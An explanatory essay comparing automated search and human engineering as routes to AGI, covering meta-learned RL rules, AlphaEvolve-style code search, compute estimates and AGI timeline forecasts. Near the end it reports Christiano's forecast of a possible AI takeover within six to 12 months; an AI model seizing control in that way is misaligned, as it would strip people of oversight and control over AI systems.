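In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes accepts that automated search will probably help to build AGI. He doubts only the scenario in which people run an outer search that finds an inner algorithm, and that algorithm is an AGI by itself even after the search has stopped. In this scenario, the search does most of the design, so nobody understands how the inner algorithm learns.

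A programmer who has a computer try several step sizes for the Pac-Man learner is running an outer search, but the search only tunes an algorithm the programmer wrote. In the scenario Byrnes doubts, the search would produce a player that plans with a world model and generates its own rewards, without the programmer knowing that it does either.

Byrnes bases part of his case on historical examples. Besides the Wright brothers, he cites researchers on artificial photosynthesis, who use automated search only for narrow choices, such as which molecule to put in one spot of a human-made design. A critic replied in the essay's comments that machine learning differs from these fields because its successes already come from an enormous automated search, namely training. Byrnes conceded that such precedents "only go so far".

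His argument about computing time is stronger. A search has to test huge numbers of candidates, so it works best on algorithms that are quick to test. A program that runs a thousand tests a second can test an image classifier a million times in 17 minutes. If a learning algorithm has to train for a week before anyone can judge it, a million tests would take 19,000 years one after another, or 19 years with a thousand running at once.

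Byrnes also argues that an algorithm hidden inside a network would run slowly. Networks with the same architecture perform nearly the same operations, mostly matrix multiplications, whatever their weights are, so a hidden algorithm that needs to sort a list has to do it by multiplying matrices. Ordinary code can sort 1,000 numbers with about 10,000 comparisons, while a single fully connected layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs takes a million multiplications. Programmers who knew that the algorithm sorted lists would write that part as ordinary code.

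Another commenter expected the penalty to be well under a factor of ten, because engineers can choose an architecture that suits both the chip and a wide range of calculations. Neither side measured it. Language models that write and run code have since weakened the argument, because they can use an ordinary program to sort a list, for example. Running code doesn't help with learning itself if the steps of learning still happen inside the network.

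### Five ways to get a learner

Byrnes then considers five ways an AI system could come to build an ever-growing understanding of the world.

| Source of the understanding | Byrnes's assessment |
|---|---|
| The human-written learning algorithm stays on while the system is in use | The most plausible route, and the one human learning resembles |
| A search finds a learner that starts with no knowledge, and restarts it after every change | Too slow for the search to do most of the design |
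| A search changes the learner but keeps what earlier versions learned | People have to design how the system stores knowledge, so they do much of the design |
| People write the starting knowledge, and the learner extends it | The same |
| Training produces a model that already knows a great deal and can extend its knowledge by itself | Unlikely but possible; the weakest link in his argument |

Human evolution worked by automated search. Byrnes thinks a learner starting from nothing would need weeks or months, and perhaps more than a year, to acquire common sense. Suppose each run takes a month and reveals only whether the latest version beat the previous one. Ten years of runs would give 120 yes-or-no answers, or 120 bits of information. That might be enough to set some adjustable numbers, but hardly enough to design a new kind of learner from scratch. Programmers would meanwhile look at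 what went wrong in each run, form a hypothesis and change the code.

The calculation depends on each run being long and giving only one bit of information. A search gets much more information if it can evaluate a learner after a short run or identify which parts of the learner to change.

### A model that knows a lot and can still learn

The last row of the table matters most because it describes what developers of language models are attempting. Training gave GPT-3 broad knowledge and some ability to learn from its prompt. Byrnes gave two reasons to doubt that such a model could keep learning without limit. The first is his objection about solving the central problem of AGI twice, and the second is that training for knowledge may work against training for learning.

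Suppose developers train a model to read a biology textbook and answer a quiz. The model can succeed by learning from the book during the task or by already knowing biology. The more biology it already knows, the less it gains from learning during the task. Developers can reward knowledge alone by taking the book away, but rewarding learning alone is harder because prior knowledge nearly always makes a task easier. This problem did not arise in evolution because the genome is too small to store a textbook's worth of knowledge.

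Later experiments found that this conflict is real but training can sometimes overcome it. In 2022 Stephanie Chan and colleagues at DeepMind trained transformers to label pictures of handwritten characters. The models learned from examples in the prompt when the characters came in clusters and most were rare, as with words in ordinary text. Models that learned this way tended to be worse at storing labels in their weights, but a model could do both if a few characters were common and very many were rare. In 2023 Aaditya Singh and colleagues trained similar models for longer and found that the ability to learn from the prompt often faded as they memorised the answers. Penalising large weights, which limits how much a network can memorise, helped preserve that ability. Byrnes had suggested that evolution made brains learn through a limit of this kind.

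In 2022 Shivam Garg and colleagues studied what a model does when it learns in context. They trained a transformer on prompts that each followed a different random linear rule with 20 inputs. Given examples of a new rule, it predicted further answers about as well as least squares, the standard statistical method for the job, though nobody had programmed that method into it.

Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2023 how attention could do something similar. Suppose a prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and asks what goes with 3. An ordinary learner could predict w × input, starting with w = 0. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 gives

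w = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2

and a prediction of 2 × 3 = 6. A simplified attention layer can reach the same answer without calculating w. It multiplies each known answer by how well its input matches the new one, then adds the results:

0.2 × (2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)) = 6

Small transformers trained on such problems came close to this calculation. In those cases, gradient descent had produced a network that in effect ran gradient descent on its prompt. Later in 2023, Lingfeng Shen and colleagues argued that full-sized language models probably learn from their prompts in some other way, because the order of the examples affects them differently than it affects gradient descent.

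These results contradict Byrnes's claim that people directly invented every known learning algorithm. He added a note to the essay admitting that GPT-3 learns in a sense, but he doesn't think it is the right kind of learning for AGI. He gives the example of someone who takes a job repairing bicycles and builds up thousands of linked facts, such as how a loose chain looks and what it feels like to the rider. The brain stores these facts so that the right one comes to mind at the right moment, and each can support further ideas. He doubts that activations or a collection of notes can do this.

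One commenter saw no reason why an external memory couldn't let a model with frozen weights keep learning. Another expected future models to change their own weights after release, using an update rule acquired in training. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 support the commenters on tasks lasting hours, since it learned unfamiliar games with frozen weights. Nobody has shown that this works over a year in a repair shop. If it does, training will have produced much of AGI's learning algorithm, through the least likely of Byrnes's five routes.

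### Clune's case for search

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) calls the usual approach to AI research the manual path. Researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, and then someone has to combine them. He lists dozens of candidates, including attention, memory, world models, exploration and ways to prevent forgetting, and says the list is far from complete.

Combining the parts of an AGI could be harder than finding them, since a version of one part may work well only with particular versions of the others. If an AGI needed 40 parts and each came in three versions, there would be 3⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁹, combinations. Clune thought that finding one that works might take a huge team years, like the Apollo programme, whereas scientists advance their careers by publishing several papers a year in small teams.

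His alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, which would learn as much of the design as possible. Its three pillars are searching for network architectures, searching for learning algorithms, and generating the environments in which agents learn. Like Sutton, he cited computer vision, where learned networks replaced hand-designed features, and he expected the same to happen to learning algorithms. He also pointed out that evolution is the only method known to have produced general intelligence, though it used an enormous amount of computation.

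Clune and Byrnes both appeal to Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*. Clune reads it as support for simple searches that can use more computing power. Byrnes answers that people wrote every learning algorithm Sutton praises. Both readings are fair, because Sutton's examples don't show whether people or automated search should design the learning algorithm.

Part of Clune's forecast has held up well. He described networks whose activations implement a learning algorithm. Earlier researchers had trained such networks on simple RL tasks until the networks learned when to explore and when to use what they knew. A year after his forecast, language models trained only to predict text acquired a much broader version of this ability.

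His forecast for architectures has been less accurate so far. When he wrote, architectures found by automated search had the best results on two well-known image tests, and he expected such searches to replace human designers over the following years and decades. The transformer, which people designed, still dominates language modelling.

Clune considered environments the hardest pillar. Self-play can give an agent steadily better opponents at Go, but playing Go will not teach it to drive or write poetry. A search also cannot simply favour environments that produce more intelligence, because for most of the search there would be no measurable difference to select on. Bacteria, for example, would all score zero on an IQ test, so selecting them by their scores would achieve nothing. Selecting for a measurable goal can also lead a search in the wrong direction. Rewarding engineers for heating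 food faster would not have led them to the microwave oven, which came out of work on radar.

In 2019 Clune and colleagues tried another approach with an algorithm called POET. It generated obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers, kept the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard, and moved walkers between them. Some walkers mastered courses that they could not have learned by training on those courses alone, because they had picked up a useful skill on a different course. But POET could only vary the obstacles its designers had given it, such as gaps and stumps, so it was far from generating a world in which an agent could learn science.

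Clune thought automated search was somewhat more likely than the manual path to reach AGI first, but said he was highly uncertain. He also expected the manual path to produce more useful systems in the near to middle term, and it has done so.

### Learning rules found by machine

Byrnes's critics cited a Google project that Co-Reyes and Miao, in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, present as a step towards automating the design of RL algorithms. The search combined simple mathematical operations into loss functions, trained agents with each, and altered the best. It rediscovered temporal-difference learning. One of its new rules was

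loss = δ² + 0.1 × Q

where δ is the temporal-difference error and Q is the agent's estimate of the value of its move. The extra term discourages estimates that are too high.

Byrnes replied that the part the search discovered contained at most 104 bits, about as much as 13 characters of text, while people wrote the thousands of lines of code needed to run it. The researchers had also made sure that temporal-difference learning was among the possible answers. He is right about the division of labour, but the example also shows that a search can find a useful rule while supplying little information, provided that people supply the rest.

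*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) gave a search more freedom. The search covered both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions, and it produced an alternative to the value function V(s). It used only toy problems, yet agents trained with the resulting rule learned to play Atari games reasonably well.

The same line of work led to DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published in *Nature*. A DiscoRL agent in Pac-Man would output the usual probability for each move, along with extra predictions that have no predefined meaning. A second network, the meta-network, replaces the equations for δ and V(s). It takes in the agent's predictions and rewards and computes the loss that the agent is trained to reduce.

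The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first rule is useless. Many agents learn under this rule at once, each in its own environment. The program then estimates how a small change to the meta-network would have affected the agents' performance, adjusts the meta-network to improve it, and repeats. When the search ends, researchers can use the finished rule to train new agents.

Oh and colleagues produced one version, Disco57, by running the search on 57 Atari games, then used it unchanged to train agents on two other collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30. For Disco103, they added those collections to the search. They tested both versions on three games that neither search had used: the survival game Crafter, the dungeon exploration game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL beat or rivalled the best existing rules on several benchmarks, and that it improved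 as the search used more games, more varied games and more experience.

Byrnes had not seen a result like this when he wrote in 2021 that attempts to discover a learning algorithm from scratch had, tellingly, not reached the state of the art. The search also got around his argument about slow runs, because it computes which way to change every weight in the meta-network, not just whether the last version was better. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), a smaller experiment modelled on DiscoRL, the search for Disco103 used 2,048 processor cores for 60 hours. Disco57 reached its best rule after about 34 billion steps of play. That would take one player 72 years at 15 moves a second, but it is a small amount of computing for a large AI company.

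People still chose the agent's networks, the form of its outputs, the games and their rewards, and the procedure for improving the meta-network. In a commentary for *Nature*, Lehman (2025) identifies the main conceptual advance as a new way to describe the space of possible rules, broad enough to contain new ones but smooth enough to search. The search therefore can't find a fundamentally different kind of RL unless people first think of a larger space. Lehman also doubts that a series of small improvements can produce endless innovation, and points out that this kind of search does not address the problem of writing a good reward.

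A rule in the form of a network can also be hard to repair. Oh and colleagues could tell that some of their rule's predictions anticipated large rewards, but they have no short equation to correct. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) tested Disco103 on tasks where an agent's partners also learn, and compared it with MAPPO, a human-designed algorithm. Disco103 was sensitive to the agent's partners in ways that MAPPO was not. Changing the usual settings, such as how fast agents learn, made no measurable difference to Disco103's results, so engineers would probably have to search for a new rule to change its behaviour.

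DiscoRL therefore shows that automated search can design the core rule of a learning algorithm at an affordable cost. It does not refute Byrnes's wider prediction, because people still designed the rest of the agent.

### Searching with language models

Lehman thinks the consensus now favours searches in which language models write the candidates. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) compared several kinds of search and also recommended trying language models.

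The best-known system of this type is AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025. A person supplies a working program and another program that scores it. A language model proposes changes to the code, the computer runs and scores each new version, and the best ones go into a database of examples for the model to use in the next round. Because the model was trained on code that programmers have written, its changes are more likely to improve the program than random mutations are.

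Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution* credits AlphaEvolve with improving on 50-year-old methods for multiplying matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices using seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices using 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48 when the entries are complex numbers. DeepMind also said the system had sped up part of the training of its Gemini models, cutting total training time by 1 per cent.

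Researchers have since pointed such searches at learning algorithms:

- In *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, AlphaEvolve found new methods for games with hidden information that beat the best existing ones. One of them changes how much weight it gives to past experience when results become volatile.
- In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), the search rewrites the code of the update rule, while people fix the network's architecture, the optimizer and the training loop.
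- *RLDISCOVER* (2026) compared evolved algorithms with its researchers' own version of SAC, a standard RL algorithm. The median improvement over 17 tasks was 39.8 per cent. On a simulated running cheetah the return rose from 302 to 647, but on a simulated ant it rose by 1.4 per cent, far less than the results varied.

These searches produce ordinary code, which people can read and which avoids the inefficiency of an algorithm hidden in a network. When a commenter raised this inefficiency in 2021, Byrnes said that searching over low-level computer code would solve it but didn't seem feasible. Language models can now do something close to this by searching over source code.

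Automated searches still need a quick and trustworthy way to score candidates. This is easy for matrix multiplication, where a computer can check the answer and count the steps. An algorithm for AGI might show its advantage only in a large network or after months of learning. The transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with scale, so a search that tested only tiny networks could easily reject a similar architecture. These searches are best at improving an algorithm when researchers already know how to recognise a better one.

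### AI systems as researchers

An AI system that did research the way people do would not need a score defined in advance. It could read the literature, suggest why language models forget, design an experiment and revise what it measures. Byrnes expects people to build AGI through ordinary engineering. In this case the engineering would still be ordinary, but an AI system would do it.

In March 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "I bet there is another new architecture to find" and compared the likely gain to that of transformers over LSTMs, according to Marcus in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. As quoted, Altman suggests that researchers look for it "with AI's help", but those words are in square brackets, so they are Marcus's gloss on the talk.

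Marcus treats the remark as a retreat, because Altman had claimed 14 months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. But The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* reports a talk at Stanford in which Altman called betting against the scaling of language models "quite misguided". The two remarks are compatible, because the transformer made scaling more worthwhile. Altman's bet that something similar will happen again suggests that he expects more than scale, but it doesn't admit that scaling has failed. He also said at Stanford that language models seem much worse than people at very long tasks requiring good judgement, which would include most attempts to invent an architecture.

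Anthropic has made the largest claim about how much research AI already does. In September 2026 it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work. The figure needs independent confirmation because Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. It also doesn't separate new ideas from well-run experiments on old ones.

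Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, from the same month, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. This is consistent with the 26 per cent figure. Even if that figure measured working time and Claude did its share instantly, the other 74 per cent would still take as long as before, so the pace would rise by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. To double the pace, AI would have to remove half of the total time, including slow parts such as waiting for large training runs and deciding what to try next.

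Outside evidence suggests that deciding and judging are the harder parts of research to automate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both sets of results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same outcome. Two cases can't establish a general limit, and both companies have since released stronger models. But the agents failed to produce research that experts in the subject would accept, which is the skill a search for a new paradigm would need most. Until agents can do that reliably, they are more likely to help people build and test their own ideas faster than to find the missing algorithm themselves.

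## What each view implies for when AGI arrives

AGI could need a new paradigm and still arrive soon, although people who think it needs one often conclude that it must be far off. The date depends on how long the missing idea takes to find, how much computing power it needs, and how quickly people can turn a first version into something general.

### Waiting for the next big idea

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates the wait for a new paradigm from the dates of earlier ones. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If T years have passed since the last advance of a given size, the chance of another within t years is

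P = t / (T + t)

The formula assumes that the present is a random moment in the gap between two advances. A random moment has a 25 per cent chance of falling in the last quarter of the gap. If nine years have passed and this is the last quarter, the whole gap will last at most 12 years, so the next advance is at most three years away.

The transformer appeared nine years before Alexander wrote, so he gives an equally important advance a 25 per cent chance within three years and a 50 per cent chance within nine. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance is 25 per cent within a little over five years and 50 per cent within 16. Believers in language models expect AGI to take about three to five years.

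One objection to Alexander's formula is that researchers find the easy ideas first, so later ones should take longer. He answers that fields also gain researchers as they age, which tends to keep the time between advances roughly constant. He thinks the formula is more likely to overestimate the wait than underestimate it, because the number of AI researchers has grown exceptionally fast.

One can also assume that big advances arrive at random, averaging one per decade, regardless of when the last one occurred. The chance of at least one within t years is then 1 − e^(−t/10), which gives 26 per cent within three years, almost the same as Alexander's figure, and 59 per cent within nine. The agreement is weak support, however, because both estimates rely on the same few dates.

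The choice of landmark matters much more than the choice of formula. In Alexander's formula, the time needed to reach 25 per cent is always a third of T:

| Last advance of the size needed | Years since | 25 per cent chance within | 50 per cent chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| The transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years 4 months | 16 years |
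| Neural networks, 1950s | About 70 | 23 years | 70 years |

Someone who expects AGI to need a principle outside deep learning, which is the bottom rung of the ladder of novelty, could reasonably choose the last row. People also tend to recognise landmarks only in hindsight. Few researchers in 2018 would have ranked the transformer alongside deep learning, and the next landmark could already be in a little-read paper.

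Alexander's estimate also assumes that one advance is enough. At a rate of one per decade, the chance of at least two advances within three years is only 4 per cent, and the chance within ten years is 26 per cent. Sutton's OaK needs at least two: a reliable form of continual learning and a way to construct new features. Some big advances may also not provide what is still missing for AGI. If only one in three does, the chance of a useful one within three years falls from 26 to about 10 per cent. The calculation is a good reason not to assume that needing a new paradigm rules out AGI this century, but it can't show when AGI will arrive.

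### A lifetime of computation

A lack of computing power could delay AGI even after someone has the right idea. One way to estimate how much AGI needs is to calculate how much computation a human brain performs while a person grows up. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, judged that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match the human brain, though he thought anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ was plausible. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in 30 years (about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds).

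Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, or 20 times Carlsmith's figure for a person. If Carlsmith's figure is roughly right, GPT-4's training used more computation than a person's learning does, so GPT-4 must have fallen short of AGI because it lacked a better algorithm, better experience to learn from, or something that people inherit.

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, made a much larger estimate in 2020 by calculating how much computation it would take to rerun evolution. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals with nervous systems were alive at any time over a billion years, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, and that the average one had a brain like a tiny worm's, performing 10⁴ operations a second. Multiplying these gives a total on the order of 10⁴¹ operations, about 5 × 10¹⁵ times the computation used for GPT-4. If training runs grew fourfold every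 year, they would take 26 years to reach that total, and the supply of chips and electricity would probably stop that growth long before then.

The two figures rest on very different assumptions. The lifetime figure applies only if engineers already have an algorithm as efficient as the brain's. It excludes the computation needed to produce whatever the genome provides, and it counts one successful training run but not the failed experiments before it. A laboratory that needed a thousand full-sized attempts would use 10²⁷ operations.

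The evolution figure is based on a search no more efficient than mutation and selection, which has to run the nervous system of every animal that ever lived. Automated searches such as DiscoRL are much more efficient. However, Cotra's figure leaves out the compute needed to simulate the animals' environment. It is a reasonable guess at the compute needed for the least efficient kind of search, whereas the lifetime figure is closer to what direct design would need if it succeeded.

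In *Foom & Doom 1*, a 2025 essay on how suddenly AGI might arrive, Byrnes also argues from the brain but expects AGI to need even less computing power. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could both train and run an AGI that thinks as well and as fast as a person. He puts training at a thousandth of the computing power that language models were using in 2022. If that means GPT-4, which OpenAI trained that year, the total is 2 × 10²² operations, or about eight months of brain activity at Carlsmith's central figure. A card performing 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about six years. Byrnes expects training to take a couple of weeks, so developers would have to spread it over more than a hundred cards, which is still a trivial amount of hardware for a large company.

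Jacob Cannell gives a higher estimate in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a reply to Yudkowsky's prediction that AI will suddenly leap far beyond people. He estimates that a brain performs 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations in total by age 32, and that equivalent training on graphics chips would take 10²⁴ to 10²⁶. Part of the difference comes from memory access. By his figures, a high-end chip can do 10¹⁵ multiplications a second but can fetch only about 10¹² numbers from memory in that time. If the brain's work consists mainly of reading a huge number of different synapses, a chip doing the same work would spend most of its time waiting for data from memory.

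Cannell also doubts that a vastly more efficient algorithm exists. He argues that evolution tested neural circuits for hundreds of millions of years and kept reaching similar solutions, which he thinks AI researchers have now rediscovered. The claim that they have been rediscovered is hard to reconcile with how much more text a language model needs than a child. The argument from evolution is a better objection to Byrnes, because the human brain shows that general intelligence is possible with about 10²⁴ operations but doesn't show that it is possible with 2 × 10²². However, even Cannell's highest figure is only five times the computing power used for GPT-4. On either estimate, a lack of computing power would not delay a company that had the right algorithm.

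### From a first version to AGI

The transformer appeared in 2017 and ChatGPT in 2022. Alexander thinks a new paradigm would take less time to reach its full effect, because developers spent most of those five years building up the large amounts of computing power they now have. If someone discovered one in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly train a model the size of a human brain.

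This is plausible if the new algorithm suits the hardware. The chips in today's data centres are best at multiplying large matrices, and training a transformer uses them well because it processes every position in a text at once. A learner that has to update its weights after each moment of experience before it can process the next might leave most of a chip idle. It might also learn mainly by acting, in which case adding chips wouldn't speed up the experience it gets in a factory or a hospital. And if Javed is right that successful companies can't switch to an algorithm that does worse at first, the owners of the data centres may be slow to adopt the new one.

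Byrnes expects the delay to be short even without large data centres. He thinks it might take 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the first version that does anything impressive to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. Thirty researchers could do that much work in a year, and he estimates two years or less. By his reading, the same progress takes millions of person-years of research in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which language models become superintelligent, and AI systems presumably do most of that research.

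Byrnes's argument depends on how the new kind of AI would learn. Language models became useful early because they imitate what people have already written. A learner that starts with random weights and learns everything for itself, as AlphaZero did with Go, would have to master language and do something language models can't before anyone found it useful for intellectual work. Byrnes thinks any obstacle that could keep it from superintelligence would have stopped it before that point. Developers could then give it more simulated neurons, run it faster, and make copies that share what they learn. If they got stuck, they could look for tricks in some 100,000 papers on the brain.

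The usual reply, which Byrnes associates with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is that weaker versions would appear first and people would notice them. Developers can make a system faster or larger, or run more copies of it, before it reaches human level as well as afterwards. A company whose learner was somewhat worse than a person could run thousands of copies, sell their work and attract investors. Competitors would copy the method, and systems would improve steadily for several years.

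Byrnes answers that progress can be gradual only if some bottleneck is slow to remove and keeps the system short of superintelligence while still letting it do impressive things. He can't think of one, but the need for real-world experience is a fairly obvious candidate. A learner can run thousands of programming experiments an hour, but a single business decision can take months to play out. It might therefore become excellent at programming, which people would certainly notice, years before it could run a company.

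The history of Go gives some support to both positions. AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, five months later. A small team's program therefore crossed the range of top human players very quickly. But other programs had already reached a strong amateur level by 2012, and DeepMind published the first victory before the match with Lee, so anyone following computer Go had some warning. Cannell adds that Go is a poor guide to the real world, because a tiny program can predict everything that happens on the board and because AlphaZero surpassed people by playing far more games than anyone could in a lifetime.

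Cannell also calculates how fast an AGI could improve itself by designing and training successors. Soon after GPT-4's release, he counted fewer than a million high-end AI chips in the world, which together could perform about 10²⁶ operations a day. If each step beyond human level needs ten times as much training as the last, and human level took 10²⁶ operations, the next step would take ten days on all of those chips. If human level took only 10²⁴, the first two steps would take little more than a day in total, and the third would take ten days. The world has many more chips now, so these times would be shorter. A large improvement within hours is still unlikely if Cannell's estimates of the training required are right, but the limit is compatible with Byrnes's two years.

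### Forecasts with dates

These disagreements lead to very different dates, although the forecasters also mean different things by AGI.

In *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!*, Byrnes expects "superintelligent brain-like AGI between 5 and 25 years from now", but adds that it could take less time or more. The range is wide because his argument doesn't imply a date. He points out that some simple ideas, such as putting wheels on suitcases, could have come many years earlier, and that mathematicians still haven't proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize. In *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, a Doom Debates interview, he said he didn't expect AGI that year or the next, and he dismissed Amodei's forecast that AI would be doing Nobel-quality research in 2027.

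Sutton criticises language models and thinks AGI needs new ideas, but he also thinks it could arrive by 2030. In 2025 he gave human-level intelligence a 25 per cent chance of arriving within five years and a 50 per cent chance within 15, according to IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*. IBM describes this as very optimistic compared with the views of his peers, who often put AGI decades away. In the same interview, Sutton said that breakthroughs were still needed, above all in learning from experience. His two estimates fit Alexander's formula exactly, with T equal to 15 years, though he may not have reasoned that way.

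Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and in October 2026 he said two to three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. His earliest date moved from late 2030 to late 2028. He doesn't think today's models are nearly complete. In April 2026 he listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the unsolved problems, so he evidently expects researchers to solve them soon. He also admitted, Tom's Guide reports, that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously, which is a reason to treat his dates with some caution.

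*'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala) describes Demis Hassabis's demanding definition of AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. It also mentions his proposed "Einstein Test", a test of whether a system that knew only the physics of 1911 could come up with general relativity. Standards have also risen as models have improved. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini project, said in May 2026 that seven years earlier he would probably have called today's models AGI. He now thinks they lack the ability to learn from experience and make real breakthroughs.

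### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote *AI 2027* and regularly revises its forecast dates. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

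In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tried a simple new forecasting method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. It starts with uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and points to an automated coder in May 2028.

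The predicted date depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured well. If the doubling time were ten months, the date would be early 2030. Much of the evidence for fast growth comes from surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift. Their estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, and the AI Futures Project allowed for them probably being too high. The group also used two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on METR's time horizons. All three methods gave similar dates, which made the group somewhat more confident.

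Three months later its forecasts changed sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given this less than a 4 per cent chance by November.

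All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, roughly meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Eli Lifland's median date for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time*, an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

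| Forecast | What has to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, 2026 | Superintelligent brain-like AGI | 5 to 25 years, perhaps less or more |
| Sutton, 2025 | Human-level intelligence | 25 per cent by 2030, 50 per cent by 2040 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |

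The November forecasts deserve attention because they respond to an outside evaluation of work inside a leading company, but they are fragile. The median moved by about three years in one autumn and could move back. METR said it would not be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and at the low end AI's contribution would be modest. In September, Anthropic's own system card had found no sustained doubling. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated in several ways and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but most of these methods rely on the METR report or on Anthropic's figures about its own work, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation.

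Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, though without a slowdown he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Christiano has become more alarmed. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano predicts very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to 12 months, and has called for a pause. Christiano and Byrnes now both expect fast change at some point, but Byrnes thinks a new algorithm must come first.

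If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, it could look for that algorithm itself, and Byrnes's estimate of 5 to 25 years might shrink to months. Byrnes doesn't expect this. He thinks language models will help researchers as search engines and programming libraries have, but will never become autonomous researchers or reach superintelligence, however far companies scale them. Lifland and colleagues predict nearly the opposite. By the end of 2027, anyone should be able to see whether the leading companies still need human researchers.
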